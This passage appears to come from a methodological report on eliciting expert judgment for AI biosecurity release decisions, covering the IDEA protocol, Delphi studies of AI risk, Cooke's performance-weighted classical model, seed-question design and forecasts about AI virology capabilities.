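The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that lets experts talk to one another. The experts first investigate the question and make a private estimate, usually with the four-step interval question. They then see and discuss one another's estimates with a facilitator's help. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these mathematically, often by averaging them.

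In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Participants don't have to agree, and they revise their estimates only once, so dissenters can't end the exercise sooner by giving in.

Talking directly clears up misunderstandings much faster than exchanging letters through a facilitator. But some of the social pressure returns, since everyone can hear who is speaking. The junior virologist might still say nothing in the discussion, but she can write 5% in her second estimate without the famous designer knowing.

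Suppose five experts estimate what percentage of the beginners in the protein-model trial will finish within ten days.

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% | Learned that some of E's students had managed similar tasks |
| B | 10% | 12% | Same as A |
| C | 15% | 15% | No change |
| D | 40% | 20% | Had thought the task ended with a design on the computer, not a laboratory test |
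| E | 60% | 45% | Had thought participants could ask colleagues for help |

The median, or middle answer, is 15% both times. The middle half of the answers (with five people, the second lowest to the second highest) narrows from 10–40% to 12–20%. The mean falls from 26% to 20% because the two highest estimates came down. The organisers could report "a median of 15%, with the middle half between 12% and 20%", but that would hide the answer of E, who still says 45% and is the only one who has taught such students. With so few experts, the organisers should publish all five answers and the reasons for them.

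### Experiments with Delphi, meetings and averages

Delphi takes more work than a meeting or a simple average of private estimates, so it should produce better answers than both. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Compared with averaged estimates from people who never interacted, Delphi groups did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five and worse in one, with two ties.

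If Delphi and simple averages were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to two would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The same calculation for Delphi against meetings, where the split was five to one, gives about 22%, so the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting is rather thin. Counting wins also ignores their size. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so a developer has little reason to prefer it to a well-run alternative that is faster.

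They also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original, which makes it hard to generalise. Armstrong (1999), introducing their review, adds that the few studies of Delphi's accuracy often leave out the conditions in which it was used. It is therefore hard to say which part of the procedure helps.

The early experiments that Sackman describes had mixed results. Norman Dalkey of RAND asked almanac-type questions and found anonymous groups slightly more accurate than meetings, but the difference could have been chance. Robert Campbell randomly assigned graduate students to Delphi groups or meetings and had them forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better, but Campbell's meetings had no leaders and had to discuss each indicator for a fixed time. Farquhar used a complex software estimation problem, and the groups that met face to face did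 substantially better. Perhaps they needed to work through the problem together, which is hard to do by questionnaire. Estimating how someone might misuse a protein model is arguably closer to Farquhar's problem than to an almanac question.

### Sackman's critique

Sackman worked on his critique at RAND, where Delphi began, and expanded it into a book in 1975. He concluded that organisations should stop using conventional Delphi until someone validated it scientifically. He complained that organisers chose experts without explaining how, asked vague questions, accepted snap answers and then presented the result as the experts' considered judgment.

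Sackman timed himself as a panellist in a Delphi on future communications in the home. Its director said the 207 questions should take no more than an hour. Sackman needed 65 minutes, or 19 seconds a question, and told the director that he had no confidence in his answers.

Delphi's defenders replied that Sackman was blaming the method for badly run studies. This is a fair reply to the complaints about vague questions and snap answers, which a developer can address by writing better questions and allowing more time. Sackman himself wrote that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also criticised the experiments unevenly, listing many faults in Campbell's and none in Farquhar's, whose results favoured meetings.

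The reply is weaker against Sackman's charge that Delphi manufactures agreement, because showing panellists the group's answer is part of the method. He compared this with Sherif's dark-room experiments, and argued that once panellists know the median, they have in effect been told the "correct" answer.

Rowe and Wright's count is some evidence against this. If experts merely shifted towards the middle of their first answers, the final result should be about as accurate as a simple average of those answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve of sixteen comparisons, so some of the experts who changed their answers had probably learned something.

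### Learning or conformity

Experts' answers can converge without the experts learning anything. Suppose the facilitator in the example had held no discussion and had shown the five experts only the median of 15%, and that each expert had then moved halfway towards it. Their answers would have been 10%, 12.5%, 15%, 27.5% and 37.5%. The full range would have narrowed more than it did after the discussion, but D and E would still have misunderstood the question.

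False information can produce agreement just as well as true information. In a 1930s study that Sackman describes, Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party in 1936. When they had no information, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When the same people saw past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five, the range narrowed to 160,000 to 180,000. Another group saw the correct figures, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 33,000 to 38,000, about a fifth of the misled group's estimates.

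Dalkey found that showing people only the median produced as much agreement as showing them reasons too, so the agreement looks more like conformity than persuasion.

The easiest way for organisers to check whether people learned something or merely conformed is to ask everyone who changes an answer to say why. "I didn't know that suppliers screen such short sequences" suggests learning, while "I was too far from the others" suggests conformity. People may invent a respectable reason, though, so the organisers should check whether it refers to something in the feedback.

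Organisers of a large panel could show a random half of the experts only the reasons, and the other half only the median. If the first half converges about as much as the second, the arguments probably explain some of the convergence. Organisers of a small panel can include a few questions whose answers they know and see whether the median moves towards the truth as the spread shrinks. Organisers of any panel should publish the first-round answers, which are the only ones experts gave before seeing anyone else's.

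The result also depends on which panellists change their answers. On Kahan's medical panels, primary care doctors conceded more than the doctors who performed the procedures. If eight members of a ten-person panel are enthusiasts, the median will be an enthusiast's answer, and each round of feedback will draw the other two towards it. Delphi can therefore make selection bias worse while appearing to resolve a disagreement. Organisers can reduce this effect by showing the full spread of answers, or separate medians for people with and without a stake in the release.

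### Three studies of AI risk

Researchers have recently used both methods on questions about AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi with 272 experts. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, ran one with 13 experts on biological weapons and new technologies, including AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop on cybercrime.

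| | 272-expert Delphi | 13-expert Delphi | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 826 tracked invitations brought in 163 people; others nominated themselves or came through professional networks | 25 approached, 13 agreed | 20 invited, 11 accepted, 7 answered every question |
| Procedure | Three online surveys, September to November 2025 | Interviews, two surveys and two workshops, February to August 2024 | Two private estimates for each of five tasks, with discussion in between |
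| One result | 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause a catastrophe within five years | Agreement that safeguards will not keep pace with synthetic biology | Criminals' chance of making working malware rises from 25% to 30–35% with the language models of the time |

The largest study had 272 experts, but they estimated severity only for risks in fields where they claimed expertise. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, but this category covers everything from malware to nuclear arms, so few of those raters may be biologists.

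The 21% is an average, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5%. Experts assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures, and the average fell to 12% when they assumed practical, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophe" covered very different events, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, a disagreement the average doesn't show.

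The confidence interval does not allow for selection bias either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. If all 163 people from tracked invitations are among the 272 panel members, about 40% of the panel came through channels where nobody could count the refusals.

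Other procedural details could have influenced the answers. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. Experts also saw AI-written summaries of the comments above the comments themselves. In one summary, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, experts read that under practical safeguards "skepticism dominates". Anyone who stopped there would have learned which view prevailed without reading any of the arguments. The main text also defines consensus on some questions as more than 60% of experts choosing the median answer, while the supplement gives the threshold as more than 50%. Organisers should fix one definition of consensus before the first round.

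The study did handle names well. Its experts answered anonymously, but the paper names well over a hundred of them as co-authors, so readers can see who took part without learning who said what. A developer could do the same for panellists who don't need to keep their participation secret.

The 13-expert study is closer to a pre-release consultation. Sabra and colleagues looked only in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for experts with advanced degrees, publications and a good reputation, and asked participants to suggest others. They knew this risked "homophily bias", the tendency to choose similar people, but thought the subject required traditional experts.

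Twelve of the 13 experts answered the surveys. The researchers designed the first survey, which had 131 items, to take 15 to 20 minutes, or 7 to 9 seconds per item. That is faster than the pace that made Sackman distrust his own answers. However, the experts had already discussed many of the subjects in long interviews, and they had two weeks to study the weapons scenarios for the first workshop.

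Sabra and colleagues required at least 75% agreement for consensus on questions with a scale. They also introduced "tendential consensus", whose weak form required only that 75% of answers fall within three neighbouring points. Most scales had five points. If twelve people answered such a question at random, at least nine would land on a particular set of three neighbouring points about 23% of the time, and there are three such sets, which makes a chance consensus more likely still. A weak tendential consensus is therefore barely evidence of agreement. The researchers used the second workshop to discuss questions on which the experts clearly disagreed, partly to avoid false consensus.

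Some of the results were less alarmed than one might expect from biosecurity specialists. When the panellists ranked several threats, they were most concerned about natural outbreaks and least concerned about the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen. They also agreed that biosafety legislation was sufficient as of 2024, but doubted that it would keep up.

Experts at the workshop had to work quickly. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and estimate how likely criminals were to succeed if that task was the hardest their language model could solve. They then had five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise their estimates. These times are far longer than Sackman's 19 seconds, but in a group of four, each person could speak for little more than a minute.

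Murray, Papadatos and colleagues discovered only afterwards that two experts had misread the question, and excluded those experts' answers. If both were among the seven who finished, the results rest on five people. The discussion in the IDEA protocol is mainly meant to clear up ambiguity, so five minutes was evidently too short. Removing answers after seeing them is risky, even for a good reason, because organisers may look harder for misunderstandings in answers they dislike. It would be better to explain the question again and let the same experts answer it.

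The experts also received a starting figure of 25%, which was professional forecasters' estimate in another study of the criminals' chance of success without AI. A common baseline makes estimates of uplift comparable, but it is also an anchor, and an estimate of 30% may partly reflect the 25% the experts were given. A developer could test this by giving a random half of the panel a baseline of 10% and checking whether the estimated increase changes. Even with a shared baseline, the experts' estimates of the chance of success with a model that could solve the hardest tasks ranged from 40% to 65%.

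Three monthly rounds would not fit into most launch schedules. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it. A developer with that much time could send out the questions in the first week, hold a one-hour discussion of the two or three that the experts disagree on most, and collect revised estimates the next day.

### Viewpoints nobody recruited

Anonymity protects a junior virologist who is on the panel, but if nobody invited her, further rounds will only circulate what the other members already know. A panel of twelve protein designers, for example, might exchange excellent arguments for a month without anyone mentioning how a DNA supplier handles a suspicious order.

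Sabra's panel had this kind of gap because the researchers deliberately left out specialists in the newer technologies to focus on biosecurity. The panel then named AI protein-design tools and language models among the technologies most relevant to synthetic biological weapons. The panel may well be right, but it had no AI specialist to say which of those tools worked as well as advertised.

Delphi makes it easier to fill a gap in the panel's expertise, because the organisers can add someone between rounds. If several experts write that they are guessing about DNA screening, someone who does that work can join for the second round. The panel should be the one to request a new member, since a developer that adds people after seeing the answers could keep adding them until it likes the result.

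Anonymity also hides the interests behind an argument. The facilitator could attach a short label to each comment, such as "uses these models daily" or "works for a competitor", but on a small panel the label may reveal who wrote the comment. Sabra and colleagues list their experts' affiliations without names, yet one entry describes a former director of a particular gene synthesis company who also co-founded an industry body. Colleagues would recognise that person.

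### Simulated experts

In their methodology for modelling AI risk, Murray and colleagues explore using language models as estimators because so few people know both AI and a particular danger well. They would first compare the models' answers with those of human experts. A developer could ask a model to answer as a virologist, a DNA-screening specialist and a drug developer, and have thirty simulated experts within minutes.

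The comparison with human experts is sensible, but it can't show that either group is right. If most of the humans are enthusiasts, a model that matches them is biased in the same direction.

Simulated experts are also likely to make the same mistakes as one another, since they run on the same model. Suppose that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of:

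σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If ρ is 0.8, the average of ten simulated experts' estimates has an error variance of 0.82σ², so together they are worth about 1.2 independent experts. A thousand would be worth only 1.25. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.7. These correlations are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones on questions with known answers. Using models from several companies would probably lower the correlation, although they are trained on much of the same text.

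A simulated specialist may also lack the knowledge that makes the real one worth inviting. The screening specialist knows which suspicious orders arrived last month and how the company handled them, and neither is likely to be in a model's training data. A developer that asks its own model whether to release the next one also has a conflict of interest, because it trained the model giving the advice.

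Language models could still help if the organisers leave their estimates out of the median. Before the first round, a model could read the questions and list ways an expert might misunderstand them, which might have saved the two answers the workshop lost. Between rounds, it could list objections that nobody on the panel had raised, and the experts could decide which to take seriously. The organisers should label everything the model writes.

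## Weighting experts by measured accuracy: Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the IDEA protocol usually count every panellist's final estimate equally. But some panellists judge the limits of their own knowledge much better than others, and a developer could try to identify them and give their estimates more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this, the classical model, in 1988. Its name reflects its links to classical statistics. By 2018 more than a hundred expert panels had used it, on subjects ranging from banking to volcanoes (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

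### From three values to a weight

The organisers ask target questions, whose answers they want, and seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. The experts must not know the answers to the seed questions. For every question, each expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges her uncertainty well, the true answer should fall below her lowest value for 5% of the questions, in each of the two middle intervals for 45%, and above her highest value for 5%. In symbols, *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the organisers work out *s*, the shares of true answers that actually fell into the four intervals. They measure how far *s* is from *p* with this sum over the intervals:

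*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The sum is zero if the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to it. The expert's statistical accuracy is then:

statistical accuracy = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom > 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*))

The chi-squared (χ²) distribution describes roughly how large 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) would be through luck alone. The score is the approximate chance that an expert with perfectly judged percentages would do at least this badly. A score near zero means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's result.

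An expert could get a good score by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also measures how much her answers narrow things down. For each question, the organisers find the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that lies in each of the expert's intervals, her information score is:

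information = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples on a scale from 0 to 100, where values of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55 and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. The organisers average each expert's score over the seeds and multiply it by the expert's statistical accuracy. An expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off, α, gets a weight of zero. The organisers then scale the remaining products so that the weights add up to one.

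Accuracy affects this product far more than information does, because experts on the same panel often differ in accuracy by a factor of thousands but in information by a factor of only about three.

*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The organisers can pick the value that gives the combined panel its best score on the seeds, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can also fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05, or set it low enough that every expert gets some weight. A developer should choose one of these methods before it sees any answers, as it should with its decision rule.

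Finally, the organisers turn each expert's three values into a full probability distribution and take the weighted average of the distributions. Averaging the values themselves would be easier, but it can give badly wrong results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

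The method suits quantities on a continuous scale, such as the percentage of beginners who finish a laboratory task, but not single probabilities, such as the chance of serious misuse within two years. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane write that it has few applications and needs many more seed questions. A developer could therefore use the classical model for the measurable parts of a misuse estimate, but would need another method for the overall probability.

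### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose a protein designer and a virologist each answer ten seed questions. The table shows where the true answers fell relative to the three values each expert gave.

| | Expected | Protein designer | Virologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
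| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) | | 15.0 | 0.89 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.002 | 0.83 |

For the protein designer, *I*(*s*, *p*) is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. For the virologist, *I*(*s*, *p*) is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89.

The protein designer claimed to be 90% sure of each range, so about one true answer in ten should have fallen outside, but six did. Three were below her ranges and three above, so she didn't generally guess too high or too low, but her ranges were much too narrow. The virologist had two true answers outside his ranges. His score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require four and a half true answers in an interval.

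The protein designer's narrow ranges do give her a better information score. If hers is 2 and his is 1, their products are about 0.004 and 0.83, so she gets less than half a percent of the weight, or none with a cut-off of 0.05.

Smaller differences in accuracy scores are much less informative. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten seeds. One scored 0.83, while the other scored only 0.39 despite giving exactly the right middle value four times. The method counts a true answer that equals the middle value as falling in the interval below it, so all four of these answers were counted in that interval. Organisers should take a score of 0.002 seriously, but not a gap between 0.4 and 0.8. Cooke likewise writes that ten seeds reveal only large differences between experts.

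### How well performance weights predict

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and used 7 to 17 seeds. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05 (Colson and Cooke, 2018), and about a third scored below 0.0001. All 320 were established specialists in their fields. This fits the earlier experiments in which people's "90%" ranges were far too narrow.

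Testing the weights is harder than testing the experts, because nobody knew the answers to the target questions in these studies, and weights will naturally look good on the seeds that produced them. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with about 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. They compared the weighted panel with an equally weighted one, scoring each by the product of its statistical accuracy and information. The performance-weighted panel scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

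One of the successes is close to the subject of a biosecurity panel. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists it as a study of how people respond to different doses of biological agents that terrorists might use. The performance-weighted panel scored about twice as high as the equally weighted one in that study. In the worst case, a study of surgical procedures, the performance-weighted panel scored less than half as high.

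Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. They did better because they were more informative, although they were slightly less accurate. On the seed questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted panels had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. Neither figure is bad, since an expert with perfectly judged percentages would average 0.5.

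Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. Someone planning a budget may accept a small loss of accuracy for a range half as wide. The trade is riskier for a developer whose release rule depends on the upper limit of a risk, because overconfident ranges make such a rule more lenient.

Performance weighting also improves single best estimates by less than it first appears. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual shortcut of averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panels, but also 1.46 times as large as those of panels that averaged full distributions with equal weights. By these figures, most of the improvement came from averaging distributions, and equal weighting gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. Even that difference may overstate the benefit of performance weighting, since this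 comparison apparently used the same seed questions to set and test the weights.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no seed questions, and they protect fairly well against overconfident experts. When experts give narrow ranges in different places, the combined range is wide enough to include the truth more often than any single expert's range does. In the 33 studies, every equally weighted panel had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.04, while most individual experts scored below that.

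The largest demonstration comes from the World Health Organization, which asked 72 experts how people around the world catch diseases from food. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the 72 passed the 0.05 level, yet the equally weighted panels had acceptable accuracy. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 69% of 112 overlapping panels, compared with 97% of the earlier studies. The 69% was measured on the same seeds that set the weights. The experts were new to the method and answered remotely, which may explain the poor scores. A developer with three weeks before a launch would probably also have to rely on remote answers from experts new to the method.

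Some independent tests have been less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the one he had removed. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found an advantage for performance weights in their first analysis but no significant difference in a larger one.

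Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose a coin lands on each side equally often, and one expert gives heads an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. They deserve equal weight. Removing one tail leaves heads in the majority, so the expert who favours heads gets 80% of the weight. The panel then gives tails only a 32% chance and is tested on the tail that was removed. This is a good objection to Clemen's test, but it doesn't show how large the advantage of weighting is. Cooke also wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable studies and has an obvious stake in his method, although he has made the data public.

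Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' scores differ mainly through luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts a thousand times. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, and luck would produce only two or three such studies. The differences between experts are therefore mostly real, though Cooke and colleagues expect that luck could explain them in about a fifth of the studies. The test covers only seeds, so it can't show that an expert who does well on them will also do well on the target questions.

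Even real differences can produce unstable weights. A study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seeds. When the researchers set the weights with 13 of the seeds, eight experts received some weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which three seeds the researchers left out. In 15 of the 33 earlier studies, one version of the method gave a single expert all the weight. If that happened on a release panel of twelve, the developer would be relying on one person's judgement, and that person might own shares in the company.

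Hanea and Nane answer that experts with zero weight still matter because their values help set the range the method uses for each question. In an earlier ice-sheet study, removing one such expert cut the accuracy of the combined estimate from 0.7 to 0.3. This is a reason to keep such an expert on the panel, but she would be right to object if the developer then said its estimate reflected her judgment.

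A Dutch study of hip fractures had both concentrated weights and unsuitable seed questions. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024) asked surgeons and surgical residents how likely very frail patients were to die within 30 days of an operation. Nine participants also answered 14 seed questions about death rates among past patients. Only two of the nine scored above 0.05, and they held 93% of the weight.

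The weighted estimate was lower than the equally weighted one for every patient. For the patient whom most participants would not have operated on, it was 50.8%, compared with 62.7% under equal weighting. The researchers suspect that the weighted estimates were too low for the sickest patients. The true answers to the seeds lay between 3.9% and 33.2%, so the seeds tested judgment about much healthier people. Participants also gave three values for each seed but chose only a ten-point band, such as 50% to 60%, for each frail patient.

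Seed questions about older, weaker AI models could mislead a developer in the same way. An expert who knows exactly how often last year's model failed may assume that the new one will fail almost as often.

The dispute is unlikely to end soon. Hanea and Nane, who favour the classical model, acknowledge that some specialists in expert judgment reject it. They cite a 2015 article by Bolger and Rowe, who argue in its title that only experiments can settle the value of unequal weights. For a release decision, the safest course is for the developer to calculate the panel's estimate with both equal and unequal weights and publish the two results. The developer can specify beforehand which estimate its decision rule will use, but it should treat the panel's answer as uncertain if the other estimate would reverse the decision.

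### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

Organisers without seed questions often rely on reputation, which seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In the hip-fracture study, the two accurate participants were both residents, and none of the four experienced surgeons who answered the seed questions passed. Nine people are too few to prove much, but larger comparisons suggest the same.

According to Colson and Cooke, Mark Burgman and colleagues reviewed six expert panels in *Expert status and performance* (2011) and found that experts' rankings of one another agreed with traditional signs of expertise, such as years of experience and publications, but not with actual performance. A 2013 study by Aspinall and Cooke also found that experts' ratings of one another corresponded poorly to their scores. Weights based on scientific citations did no better and could produce combined estimates with "unacceptably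 low" accuracy.

Precision is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Among the WHO's 72 experts, those who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.40. An expert who says "between 2% and 3%" sounds better informed than one who says "between 1% and 20%", and a developer that relied on this impression would tend to favour the less accurate one.

Experience can still be useful, because the studies measured only how well people put numbers on their uncertainty. Organisers can choose a famous virologist for her explanations, as long as they don't give her estimates extra weight because she is famous.

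### What seeds reveal about enthusiasm

Seed questions about past models can expose overclaiming. Suppose ten of them are about how well earlier biological models worked in the laboratory. For one panellist, the true answer is below her middle value on nine of the ten questions, and below her lowest value on four of those nine. Her statistical accuracy is about 0.002, so the classical model would give her almost no weight. It would give equally little to a panellist who was just as pessimistic about those biological models.

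The score does not show which way someone leans. The protein designer in the earlier example also scored 0.002, and her six misses, three too high and three too low, seemed to have no direction. But suppose half of her seeds concerned benefits and half dangers. If all her overestimates were about benefits and all her underestimates about dangers, she leaned strongly towards enthusiasm, and if it was the other way round, she leaned towards alarm. Organisers should therefore count overestimates and underestimates separately for benefits and for dangers, which takes a few minutes once they have the answers.

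Milder enthusiasm can go undetected. A panellist whose middle value is too high on eight of ten seed questions, with only one true answer outside her range, scores about 0.23, well above a cut-off of 0.05. Yet an unbiased panellist would be too high on at least eight of ten questions only about once in eighteen tries. Ten questions are too few to establish that she tends to guess high, but if most of the panel shows the same pattern, the organisers have good reason to suspect that it does.

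Weights can also increase enthusiasts' influence. Daily users may do very well on seeds about how often a model's designs work, because they have seen hundreds of those designs. If the developer uses the same weights for every question, these users will also dominate the questions about misuse, where they know less. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own seeds when a study covers several disciplines. This is fairer, but the developer then has to find seeds for each panel.

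A panellist can also cheat. The scoring rule rewards honesty on the seeds, at least over many questions, but nobody scores the target answers. An enthusiast could answer the seeds carefully, earn a large weight, and then deliberately lower her estimates of misuse. The organisers can make this harder by mixing seeds with target questions at random. Mixing works best if the seeds are forecasts, because panellists will recognise a question about last year as a seed.

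The classical model can't replace good recruitment, because no choice of weights can correct for a viewpoint that nobody on the panel holds. For any outcome, the combined probability is a weighted average of the panellists' probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Suppose the panellists put the chance that more than a fifth of beginners will finish a laboratory task at between 1% and 8%. Every weighting then gives an answer in that range. If someone who has taught such beginners would have said 40%, the developer can only learn this by inviting her.

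### Writing seeds for a biology or chemistry model

Good seeds closely resemble the target questions. Hanea and Nane rate forecasts from the same field as the most desirable, and questions about the past of a neighbouring field as a last resort. They want seeds to have exactly the same format as the target questions, and to require reasoning about uncertainty instead of testing memory. They recommend at least 15 seeds for a workshop of a day or longer, whereas Cooke originally suggested eight to ten. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable, because experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will perform in their own field.

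For a new model in biology or chemistry, organisers might use seeds like these.

| Seed question | Source of the answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the previous model's designs for a named protein bound to it in the laboratory? | The developer's unpublished records | Overclaiming about benefits |
| For what percentage of the structures added to the Protein Data Bank next month will the previous model reach a stated accuracy? | The public archive, within weeks | The same, without relying on the developer |
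| For what percentage of 100 harmless compounds did the previous model's proposed synthesis work at the first attempt? | A contract laboratory's records | Whether experts allow for practical failures |
| What percentage of biology graduates finished a harmless laboratory task with the previous model's help? | A finished but unpublished trial | Over- or underestimating help to beginners |
| What percentage of harmless test sequences did a named screening program flag? | A DNA supplier's internal test | Too much or too little trust in a safeguard |
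| How many research groups published retrained versions of a named open model in its first year? | A new count of papers and online model libraries | Knowledge of what follows an open release |

Seed questions with true answers very close to 0% or 100% are best avoided. Experts often give 0% as their lowest value for such questions, even though that value should leave a 5% chance that the truth is lower.

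Enough good seeds will be hard to find. Serious misuse, the outcome that matters most, has few known cases to ask about, and researchers can't safely create new ones. Any completed test involves an older model, so the seeds may cover too narrow a range, as in the hip-fracture study. Most published results can't serve as seeds because specialists will remember them or can look them up. Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator work directly with each expert, at least by video call, whenever the seeds concern the past.

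Most of the unpublished results belong to the developer, which could choose seed questions that make its earlier models look harmless or its favourite experts look accurate. An outside organisation could ask for a complete list of unpublished tests and pick the seed questions from it at random. Academics may also be willing to share unpublished results, as some did for OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, but seed questions for the classical model would have to be about how large an effect was, not whether a hypothesis was supported.

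Someone who knows the field also has to help write the seeds, and that person can't then answer them. If only thirty laboratories understand a model, setting aside two of their specialists to write seeds is a significant loss. Seeds also can't be reused on later panels once the organisers have published the answers.

A developer that finds only five or six good seed questions should still ask them, but shouldn't base weights on them. It can weight every panellist equally and publish the seed results next to the estimates. If most of the panel overestimated what the last model could do, readers can take that into account when they read the panel's forecasts for the new one.

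## How expert predictions about AI and biology compared with outcomes

Most developers won't have enough seed questions to find out how accurate their own panels are. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches forecasting methods, give some idea of how accurate to expect them to be. FRI surveyed specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Most respondents thought AI would take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test. They also thought it would help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did.

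### Epidemic risk and a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts by 46 experts and 22 superforecasters of the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen things AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The superforecasters gave similar answers.

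The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that companies kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against attempts to get past their refusals, and that DNA suppliers screened customers and orders. Because the 0.4% assumes private weights, a developer couldn't fairly quote it in support of open weights.

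The VCT asks for practical help with virology experiments, such as working out why one has failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. The experts whose scores serve as the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

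These experts scored just over 21% on the questions without images, a low score that partly reflects the strict marking. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all seven statements in a question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

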